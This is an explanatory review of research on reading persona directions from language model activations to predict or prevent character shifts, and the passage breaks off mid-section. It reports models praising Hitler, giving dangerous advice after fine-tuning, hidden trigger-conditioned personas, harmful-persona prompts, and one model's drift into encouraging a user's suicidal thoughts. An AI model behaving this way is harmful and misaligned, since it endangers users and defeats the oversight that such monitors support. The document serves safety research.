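# Can a model's internal persona representations predict or prevent sudden changes of character?

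## What is a sudden character shift in a language model?

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Adolf Hitler, in some cases without being asked for such content. xAI later blamed a faulty update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a precedent from 2016, when Twitter users took less than a day to bait Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler.

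A character shift happens when a language model stops answering as the helpful character its developer trained it to play and starts answering as a different one, whatever the cause. Many shifts are far milder than Grok's. Researchers have found patterns in the internal activity of language models that track which character the model is playing. Can someone who monitors these patterns predict a shift before the model writes a word? How often would the alarm be false, and would acting on it prevent the shift?

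### Many characters, one default

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer trains it only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot do this well without modelling people. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too. A sensible continuation of the story depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know. By the end of pretraining, a model can continue text in the voice of a great many real, fictional and artificial characters. Each character, with its own traits, views and manner, is called a persona.

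At this point the helpful character is only one of many the model can play. Developers can get a rough assistant out of such a "base model" by formatting the input as a conversation; one early recipe put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues and reinforce answers that are helpful, accurate and harmless, until the model plays one particular character, the Assistant persona, whenever a user writes to it.

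According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them while the others stay available. On this view, a character shift occurs when a different character is selected. The model doesn't need to learn how to act like a villain, because it already learned many villainous characters from that text.

Some of the better evidence for this picture comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared each model's internal activity in those roles with its default state. The default sat at one end of the main axis of variation, close to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. When they pushed base models towards that end of the axis, the text shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful humans,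 so post-training seems to have built on characters that were already there. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to the Assistant persona only loosely. One possible reason, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays from the blogger nostalgebraist, is that developers never fully specified who the Assistant is, and models fill the gaps from their training data.

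### What there is to measure

To compute the next token, a model turns each token so far into a list of numbers, called activations, which the model's layers then update in turn. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

A list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space that stands for a trait or a persona. The projection of an activation *h* onto a direction *v* is their dot product,

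*h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*₅₁₂₀*v*₅₁₂₀,

and if *v* has length one, the result is how far *h* lies along *v*. Researchers often find directions by subtraction. Subtracting the average activation without a trait from the average with it gives a persona vector. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues runs from the average of many other roles to the default Assistant persona, so a falling projection means that the model is moving away from its default. Altering the activations along a direction while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour, is steering.

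A monitor raises an alarm when a projection crosses a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. When shifts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 100 conversations in a million contain a shift, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10% catches 90 shifts and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

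Many papers report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms at any threshold an operator could use.

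### Three routes to a shift

A shift can start from text in the prompt, the course of a long conversation, or further training. Only training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. The three causes also differ in what an observer could read and when.

| Route | What changes | What exists before the first word of the answer | What appears only with the answer |
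|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text in front of the model | The whole prompt and the activations it produces | The output, token by token, and its activations |
| Drift | The accumulated conversation | All earlier turns, with a projection for each | The next turn |
| Further training | The weights | The training data; saved states of the model during training; the finished model's activations on test prompts; later, each user's prompt | The finished model's output |

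The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It often opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and then ask a matching question. They drew 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from a collection covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the persona.

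Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. It can happen without the user asking for it or wanting it. Lu and colleagues used other AI models to simulate users and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and in one case Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

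The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. This gives little support to the idea of momentum that the word "drift" suggests. Part of what looks like gradual drift may be a run of messages that would each have pulled the model off its default anyway. If so, drift is closer to the prompt route than its name implies.

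Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found something similar in real programming sessions that ran to thousands of steps. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Compared with meaningless filler of the same length, the real session lowered the score for Assistant-like manner by at least 0.30 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 17 of 23 models. The drop was often present at the earliest point measured. Lu and colleagues found coding conversations stable, but their conversations were short and they measured a projection, whereas Ding and colleagues graded the tone of answers and made no claim about internal states. A lower score can also reflect harmless behavior, such as a model saying it likes Python.

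Further training usually means fine-tuning, which is continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor, and trains only the small matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, LoRA trains about 328,000 numbers instead of 26 million. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model partway through training, and whoever runs the training can stop at any checkpoint and examine it.

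### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known shift by this route. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the answer contains a security hole that the user didn't request and the answer doesn't mention. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad examples.

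How often a model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf reports that the original experiment found misaligned answers on 20% of samples for eight selected questions and on 6% for a wider set of 48 fixed in advance. The selected questions are open-ended, such as how to make a quick buck or what to wish for. Later work relies heavily on those eight, so its percentages describe a model under conditions that favour misbehaviour. Even on those questions, four in five answers in the original experiment were not misaligned, which falls short of one character completely replacing another.

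In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. As Giordani (2025) points out in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the two sets contain identical answers, so the difference has to come from what the request implies about the one who answers. Supplying insecure code suggests malice when the user doesn't know about the flaws, but is ordinary helpfulness when the user asked for them.

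The educational set has turned out to be a weaker control than it first seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after training on that set, gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the questions were wrapped in classroom wording like that of the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In Nadaf's own runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure set did not produce more misbehavior than the educational one, as had been expected. Models misbehaved on 1.8% to 5.2% of samples after training on the insecure set and on 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational set.

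The basic effect is more robust than the control. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code training in four model families, using full fine-tuning for the two GPT models and LoRA for the two Qwen models. Average alignment scores fell in all four, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance instead of code. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model for wrong answers without showing it any bad examples.

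A sudden shift can also depend on both training and the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset in which earlier researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 behaves normally until a prompt asks for that format, and then it gives its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss this trigger because a fishing trip is harmless, and tests that never mention fish would miss it too.

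### Does a shift amount to a switch?

Marks and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment as re-selection, in which training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the answers in the training examples. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers and found that its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona", which fits this interpretation well. Evidence from models' internal features is also consistent with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and got misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. The training strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened those linked to refusal and to being an assistant. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features,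 they found stories of villains and domination.

Yet training on those human-written stories did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Defenders of the persona account can reply that a villainous answer to a user is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain. But we would equally expect this result if the format of the data caused much of the misalignment.

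Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rejecting the idea of a switch to a general evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more evil answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed models to be evil, the answers were worse overall but the correlation averaged only −0.08, ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Still, a model that had changed character altogether should not misbehave mainly on prompts close to its training data.

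Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning erodes the earlier alignment training, so the model reverts towards its base state. In a Qwen coding model, the base version and the insecure-code version gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the aligned version suppressed. The persona account predicts much the same result, because the base model can already produce villainous characters, so this comparison cannot decide between the two explanations. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training was not broadly misaligned at first but became so after training on the same bad advice, which counts against erosion of safety training as the full explanation. Costa and Vicente suspect that the model's mechanism for keeping characters distinct degrades, which could happen alongside a switch to another character.

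Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, and they describe a range of possibilities. The model may be a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation, it may contain a simple mechanism that chooses among personas to serve its own ends, or it may have alien goals for which the Assistant is only a mask. Measuring persona directions would be most informative in the first case and could entirely miss what drives the model's behaviour in the last.

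Current evidence suggests that personas are involved in these shifts, but "switch" is too strong a word for what fine-tuning does. Dubiński and colleagues describe "conditional personas", characters that appear only when the prompt resembles the training data. This description fits both the persona features and the distance effect. Conditional personas also make monitoring harder, because a fine-tuned model can appear unchanged on every test prompt far from its training data. Normal results on those prompts are therefore little evidence of how the model will behave on prompts closer to that data.

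## How is a persona read from a model's activations?

Researchers find a persona direction by comparing activations from two conditions, such as a model answering rudely and the same model answering politely. Methods differ in which conditions they compare, and that choice determines what the direction captures besides the persona.

### The persona vector recipe

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, Chen's team extracted vectors for seven traits from two open models. The traits included evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Later papers use the team's five steps with small changes.

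1. Describe the trait. For impoliteness, the description might mention rude, dismissive or condescending answers.
2. Write opposed instructions. Lu and colleagues, who repeated the recipe for 240 traits, had a language model write five pairs for each. In their sample pair, one instruction asks for harsh answers with no softening, and the other asks the model to stay polite even when it gives its true opinion.
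3. Collect answers to the same questions under both instructions. The questions should leave room for the trait without asking for it. A second language model, acting as judge, scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail.
4. Average the activations. At a chosen layer, take the average activation over the tokens of each answer, then average over all the answers in each set.
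5. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

In symbols, the persona vector at that layer is

*v* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*(*x*₊) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*(*x*₋),

where *h*(*x*) is the average activation over the tokens of answer *x*, the first sum runs over the *n*₊ answers that show the trait, and the second runs over the *n*₋ answers that do not.

Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that the model gave four answers:

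| Answer | Activation |
|---|---|
| Impolite | (4, 1, 5) |
| Impolite | (6, 3, 5) |
| Polite | (1, 3, 1) |
| Polite | (3, 1, 1) |

The impolite average is (5, 2, 5) and the polite average is (2, 2, 1), so *v* = (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new answer with activation (4, 7, 3) has the projection

0.6 × 4 + 0 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.

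To interpret the new answer's score of 4.8, we need the average scores on the same scale, which are 7 for impolite answers and 2 for polite ones. The new answer is slightly nearer the impolite average.

The second number varies from answer to answer but averages 2 in both sets, so it cancels out, and the 7 in the new answer has no effect. In a real model, the topic should cancel out too, because both sets answer the same questions. Any consistent difference between the sets remains in the vector, so if the impolite answers were also shorter, part of the vector would represent length.

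The recipe also depends on the model producing the trait on request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two open models. One model refused to give evil answers, so there were no activations from evil answers to average.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait. To map whole characters, Lu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts for each of 275 roles. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its default state.

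A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. In some answers the model dropped all mention of being an AI, while in others it kept its AI identity and added a few of the character's attributes. Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could yield two vectors. This gave them 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

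They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If the roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, each component would account for only a little of the variation, so reaching 70% would take many more.

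These percentages describe averages over many answers, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. On 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages, the components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the answers' content and syntax. A projection from a single answer is therefore much noisier than the map of roles suggests.

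The first component, which separates ghosts from evaluators, is very similar across models: the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two models. Later components agree less. The second separates collective characters, such as a swarm, from individual ones, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it separates informal roles from systematic ones. On the first component, the default Assistant lies only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range. On the other nine components that Lu and colleagues checked, it lies at least 27% of the way in from the nearer edge.

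Because of this result, Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis as a contrast, subtracting the average of the full role-play vectors from the average default activation. They compared it with the first principal component using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after each is scaled to length one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. They recommend the contrast for new models because another model's first principal component might represent something else.

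A low projection on the Assistant Axis doesn't identify which character has taken over. In Lu and colleagues' data, for example, angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant. Identifying an extremist persona would require another direction, such as a persona vector for evil. Beckmann and Butlin say the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space is promising but limited, since it comes from one study of fairly small open models.

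Which tokens a monitor reads also matters. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to present itself as conscious. They held the model near the Assistant end of the axis, but only while it was writing its own answers. Projections on the answers stayed close to the default, while those on the user's messages were nearly the same as without the intervention. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it reads, and its own persona only while it writes. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one conversation. If the pattern is general, a projection taken on the user's words may reflect the user more than the model's next answer.

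### Features that nobody named in advance

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both start from a list of traits or roles that someone wrote, so they can miss a persona that nobody thought to list. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations themselves. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

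*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are the dictionary directions, and all but a few of the weights *a* are zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. For Llama and Qwen models, Vetter and colleagues used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active on any one token. Because so few features can be active at once, the autoencoder does best by learning patterns that recur in text. Researchers find out what a feature stands for only after training, by looking at the passages that activate it most.

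Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. To find the features behind emergent misalignment, they ran GPT-4o and versions fine-tuned on bad advice on the same 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They kept 1,000 candidates and steered the original model with each. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less so. The researchers interpreted these ten from the passages that activated them most and named the most powerful one "toxic persona".

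The search required test prompts that bring out misbehaviour and a grader that recognises it, although nobody had to guess beforehand that a toxic character was involved. The method can therefore reveal an unexpected source of a behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, but it helps less with behaviour that nobody is testing for.

### The same words under two descriptions

In the persona vector recipe, the two sets of answers contain different words, so the vector may partly reflect the wording. Nadaf avoids this problem with a method called contrastive teacher forcing. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first writes an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then runs the model over that answer twice, once with a system prompt that describes the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance and once with a prompt that describes the writer as careful and helpful. "Teacher forcing" means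 that the model only processes the supplied text during these passes and generates nothing. Since the answer's tokens are identical, the difference in activations must come from what the model has read about the writer.

The two descriptions use different words, though, and the wording itself may affect the activations. Nadaf also points out that the extraction shows only that the model encodes the description, not whether it would act on it.

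Nadaf applied the method to medicine, finance, sports and code, with 12 pairs of descriptions in each domain. Reading 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors per domain, which Nadaf condensed into the four directions at right angles that best capture them. Four such directions span a subspace, a four-dimensional slice of the full 5,120-dimensional space. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ span the subspace for one domain and *b*₁ to *b*₄ span the subspace for another, their overlap is

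¼ × the sum of (*a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ)² over all 16 pairs.

The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average. The persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, and the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. The model seems to represent a reckless adviser in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code, which would help explain why training on bad code can change answers about other subjects.

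The comparison with chance makes this result look stronger than it is, because a large overlap across domains is not specific to personas. When Nadaf built subspaces from contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, they overlapped across domains by 0.801. Subspaces built from contrasts in topic overlapped by 0.455. The better evidence is that the persona directions, though partly related to style, are mostly separate from the other two kinds. A shared persona subspace, pooled over the four domains, overlapped the matching style subspace by 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097.

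Nadaf's directions also have an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the model's Assistant direction, so two quite different methods recover partly overlapping directions, at least in the one model Nadaf studied.

### Where the directions come from

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mainly selects among characters that a model learned in pretraining. If so, persona directions should exist before post-training starts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), using OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character named Alex, for instance as someone intent on causing harm, and had the model continue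 a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

Persona vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked. At earlier checkpoints the model could not yet write coherent text in character, so the directions may have formed even earlier. Some traits developed later than others. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens of training text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

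The researchers also added vectors from early checkpoints to the activations of OLMo-3 7B Instruct, which had been through all of post-training, and its answers showed more of the corresponding trait. Post-training had changed how readily the model expressed each trait without erasing the trait's direction.

However, the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is still well above chance, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to zero. An early vector is a rough version of the later one, and a monitor would probably work better with directions extracted from the exact model it is used on.

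Most of these results held up in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The exception, which matters for safety, is that evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished model.

Lu and colleagues found another kind of continuity in Gemma. They ran the base version over role-play answers written by the post-trained version, and the vectors for the same role in the two versions had similarities above 0.99. Some agreement was to be expected because both versions read the same text, but the base model already distinguished the roles in almost the same way. Nadaf extracted directions only from a post-trained model and did not determine their origin.

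### Correlation, cause and sole carrier

A direction can correlate with a trait, cause it, or be the model's only representation of it. Correlation is enough to warn of a shift, but preventing one by steering requires a direction that causally affects the trait. A normal reading along the direction can rule out a shift only if the model represents the trait nowhere else.

To establish correlation, researchers have to show that the projection separates answers with the trait from answers without it, on answers not used to build the vector. A persona vector always separates the averages it was built from, like the 7 and the 2 in the worked example, so that separation is not evidence of correlation. Researchers also need to rule out style, topic and length as explanations, and to test the kind of shift they want to detect, because a direction built from a model instructed to be evil may not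 track a model that became misaligned through fine-tuning.

A feature that correlates with misalignment often doesn't cause it, though it can still be a useful warning sign. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 features per model that had shifted during harmful fine-tuning and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Only 20% of them produced misaligned answers when the researchers steered with them, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect.

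To test whether a direction causes a trait, researchers add it to the model's activations, check that the trait appears while the text stays coherent, and compare the result with that of a random direction of the same size. Nadaf added the persona subspace to a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad data. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector produced no misalignment at any of these strengths. In Vetter and colleagues' strongest case, a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They tested randomly chosen features from the same pool in the other three models, and these almost never had any effect.

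The Assistant Axis passes a similar test. Qwen 3 32B normally gives its own name even when a prompt tells it to be a debugger, but after Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter. Beckmann and Butlin used a dialogue in which Qwen had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine". They shifted the stored activations of its past answers towards the Assistant without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model answered "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one answered "language model" every time. The persona apparently persists from turn to turn at least partly through these stored activations.

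Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that it can produce a trait, but researchers have to remove the direction to test whether a naturally occurring shift works through it. Removal has given weaker results. Removing the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in models that harmful fine-tuning had already misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a misaligned model while it was generating answers, misalignment fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore contributes to the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the remaining misalignment has other causes or this kind of removal is too weak to stop it.

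To show that a direction is the only carrier of a trait, researchers would have to find that removing it eliminates the trait however the trait arises, and that no separate direction can produce it. None of these studies comes close to showing this, and several results are evidence against a single carrier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil from the OLMo-3 base model through character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three resulting vectors had similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the model's evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100 on average. The vectors also produced somewhat different kinds of evil, and sadism was rare with the one from dialogues. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of five traits in two models, many geometrically different vectors had the same effect on behaviour.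 Successful steering therefore does not show that a particular vector is the model's representation of a trait.

"Evil" may not be a single trait inside a model. The three strongest features that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 led to different kinds of answers to the same prompt: a declaration that everyone should worship the speaker, a set of rules about gender, and a call for mass mobilisation. A monitor that tracks only one of these features could miss a shift in either of the others.

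## Does a reading taken before the first word predict the answer?

Most of the persona directions described so far came from finished answers. A monitor that warns before the model writes anything must base its reading on the prompt alone.

### Where a monitor can take its reading

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. At every layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the activations of the current one. In Llama 3 70B, by Beckmann and Butlin's count, the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of 128 numbers each. The model computes its first word from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Anyone with access to the model's internals can project those activations onto a persona direction before the model writes anything.

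Chat software usually adds that last token as part of the formatting between turns. *Many Are My Names* (2026) lists the five tokens that Google's Gemma models receive there: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break. The final line break is the same in every conversation, so any difference between readings at that point comes from the text before it.

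The main alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens of the answer. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in educational tasks, computes both versions and an average over the prompt, and uses the answer average in its experiments. Averaging over the answer removes much of the noise from individual words, but the reading is available only once the answer is complete, so it can only be used to predict a change in the next one.

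Random sampling also limits what any reading at the last prompt token can predict. A model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can lead to many different answers, all with the same activations at the last prompt token. Dubiński and colleagues' version of GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts that asked for the trained format, so even a perfect reading before the first word could only have put the odds at 31%.

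The activations at the last prompt token don't have to contain everything that shapes the answer. The first word depends entirely on them, but later words can also draw directly on the rest of the prompt through attention. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the whole answer a reading at this position predicts.

### What the last prompt token predicts

Earlier work found that a model's activations on the prompt contain a good deal of information about its answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained simple classifiers on these activations and could predict the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps and which character the model would choose for a story. *No Answer Needed* reports that a direction learned from trivia questions predicts, before any output, whether a model will answer correctly. The direction also worked on other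 sets of knowledge questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Neither study measured character. Emotion is closer to character, and Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then used the average activations for each emotion to compute a direction for it. They also wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood expected in the answer, such as a message from someone who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. For each prompt, they took readings at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" (the last prompt token), and over the first 20 tokens of the answer.

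The readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those over the answer, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. The two prompt readings had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other, although just a few formatting tokens separate them. A monitor that reads the user's last word may therefore mostly measure the user. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's small experiment, in which readings on the user's messages hardly depended on which persona was answering. However, eight prompts and 20 tokens are limited evidence. A model can also sound concerned or cheerful without leaving the Assistant persona.

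A much larger test appeared in November 2026. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, took 500,000 prompts from real chats and had Qwen3.5-9B write four answers to each. They averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a linear formula that predicts the mean of the four averages from the activations at the last prompt token. They scored its predictions with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall mean),

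which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the overall mean. On new chat prompts the formula reached 0.78. It reached 0.61 on WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that lead models into unexpected behaviour, and 0.50 on a set of instruction-following tests. A neural network that used the activations at every prompt token did better, with 0.88, 0.76 and 0.72, so the last token does leave some information out.

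These figures are for the whole activation, and persona is only part of it. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, persona components accounted for no more than a third of the variation in ordinary chat answers. So a forecast could score well mainly by predicting the topic correctly.

One of He and Jiralerspong's results suggests that a forecast fitted to a model's past answers depends mostly on what the prompt contains, which another model can represent nearly as well. They refitted the forecast after replacing Qwen3.5's activations on the prompt with those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. A neural network scored 0.81 with the older model's activations and 0.86 with Qwen3.5's own. When the answers came from Google's Gemma 4, it scored 0.82 with the older model's activations and 0.85 with Gemma 4's own.

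He and Jiralerspong also tried to predict behaviour. They trained classifiers to recognise deception, content about self-harm and other failures from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the activations forecast for 532 held-out WeirdChat prompts. The neural network's forecasts predicted behaviour better than a classifier trained directly on the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviours, though in some groups the gain was small. The method has to give every answer to the same prompt the same score.

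Their forecasts of how much the answers to a prompt would vary may be more useful for rare shifts, because a single good answer is weak evidence when the answers vary widely. With the better of two methods, the predicted and observed spread for Qwen3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.83 on chat prompts and about 0.6 on WeirdChat. With Gemma 4, one method did no better than chance and the other reached only 0.37.

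### Telling kinds of prompt apart

Runjin Chen and colleagues also tested their persona vectors as a way to monitor models. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), they projected a model's activations onto directions for traits such as sycophancy while it was running, and could track how strongly it expressed each trait. The paper, which proposes a drift detector for models whose internals are closed, describes their work as the state of the art among methods with access to the internals.

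Nadaf also notes a limitation that Chen's team stated. Most of the correlation between readings and traits comes from differences between kinds of prompt, and the correlation is weaker among prompts of the same kind. Nadaf doesn't report how much weaker.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher takes a reading on an impoliteness direction at the last token of each of eight prompts, then has a judge score the answers for rudeness from 0 to 100. Four of the prompts are ordinary, and four tell the model to be rude.

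| Kind of prompt | Reading | Rudeness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 15 |
| Told to be rude | 7 | 85 |
| Told to be rude | 8 | 90 |
| Told to be rude | 9 | 80 |
| Told to be rude | 10 | 95 |

The correlation between the reading and rudeness is 0.95 over all eight prompts, but only 0.40 within either kind of prompt. The reading therefore accounts for 90% of the variation in rudeness overall, but only 16% within either kind (the squares of the correlations).

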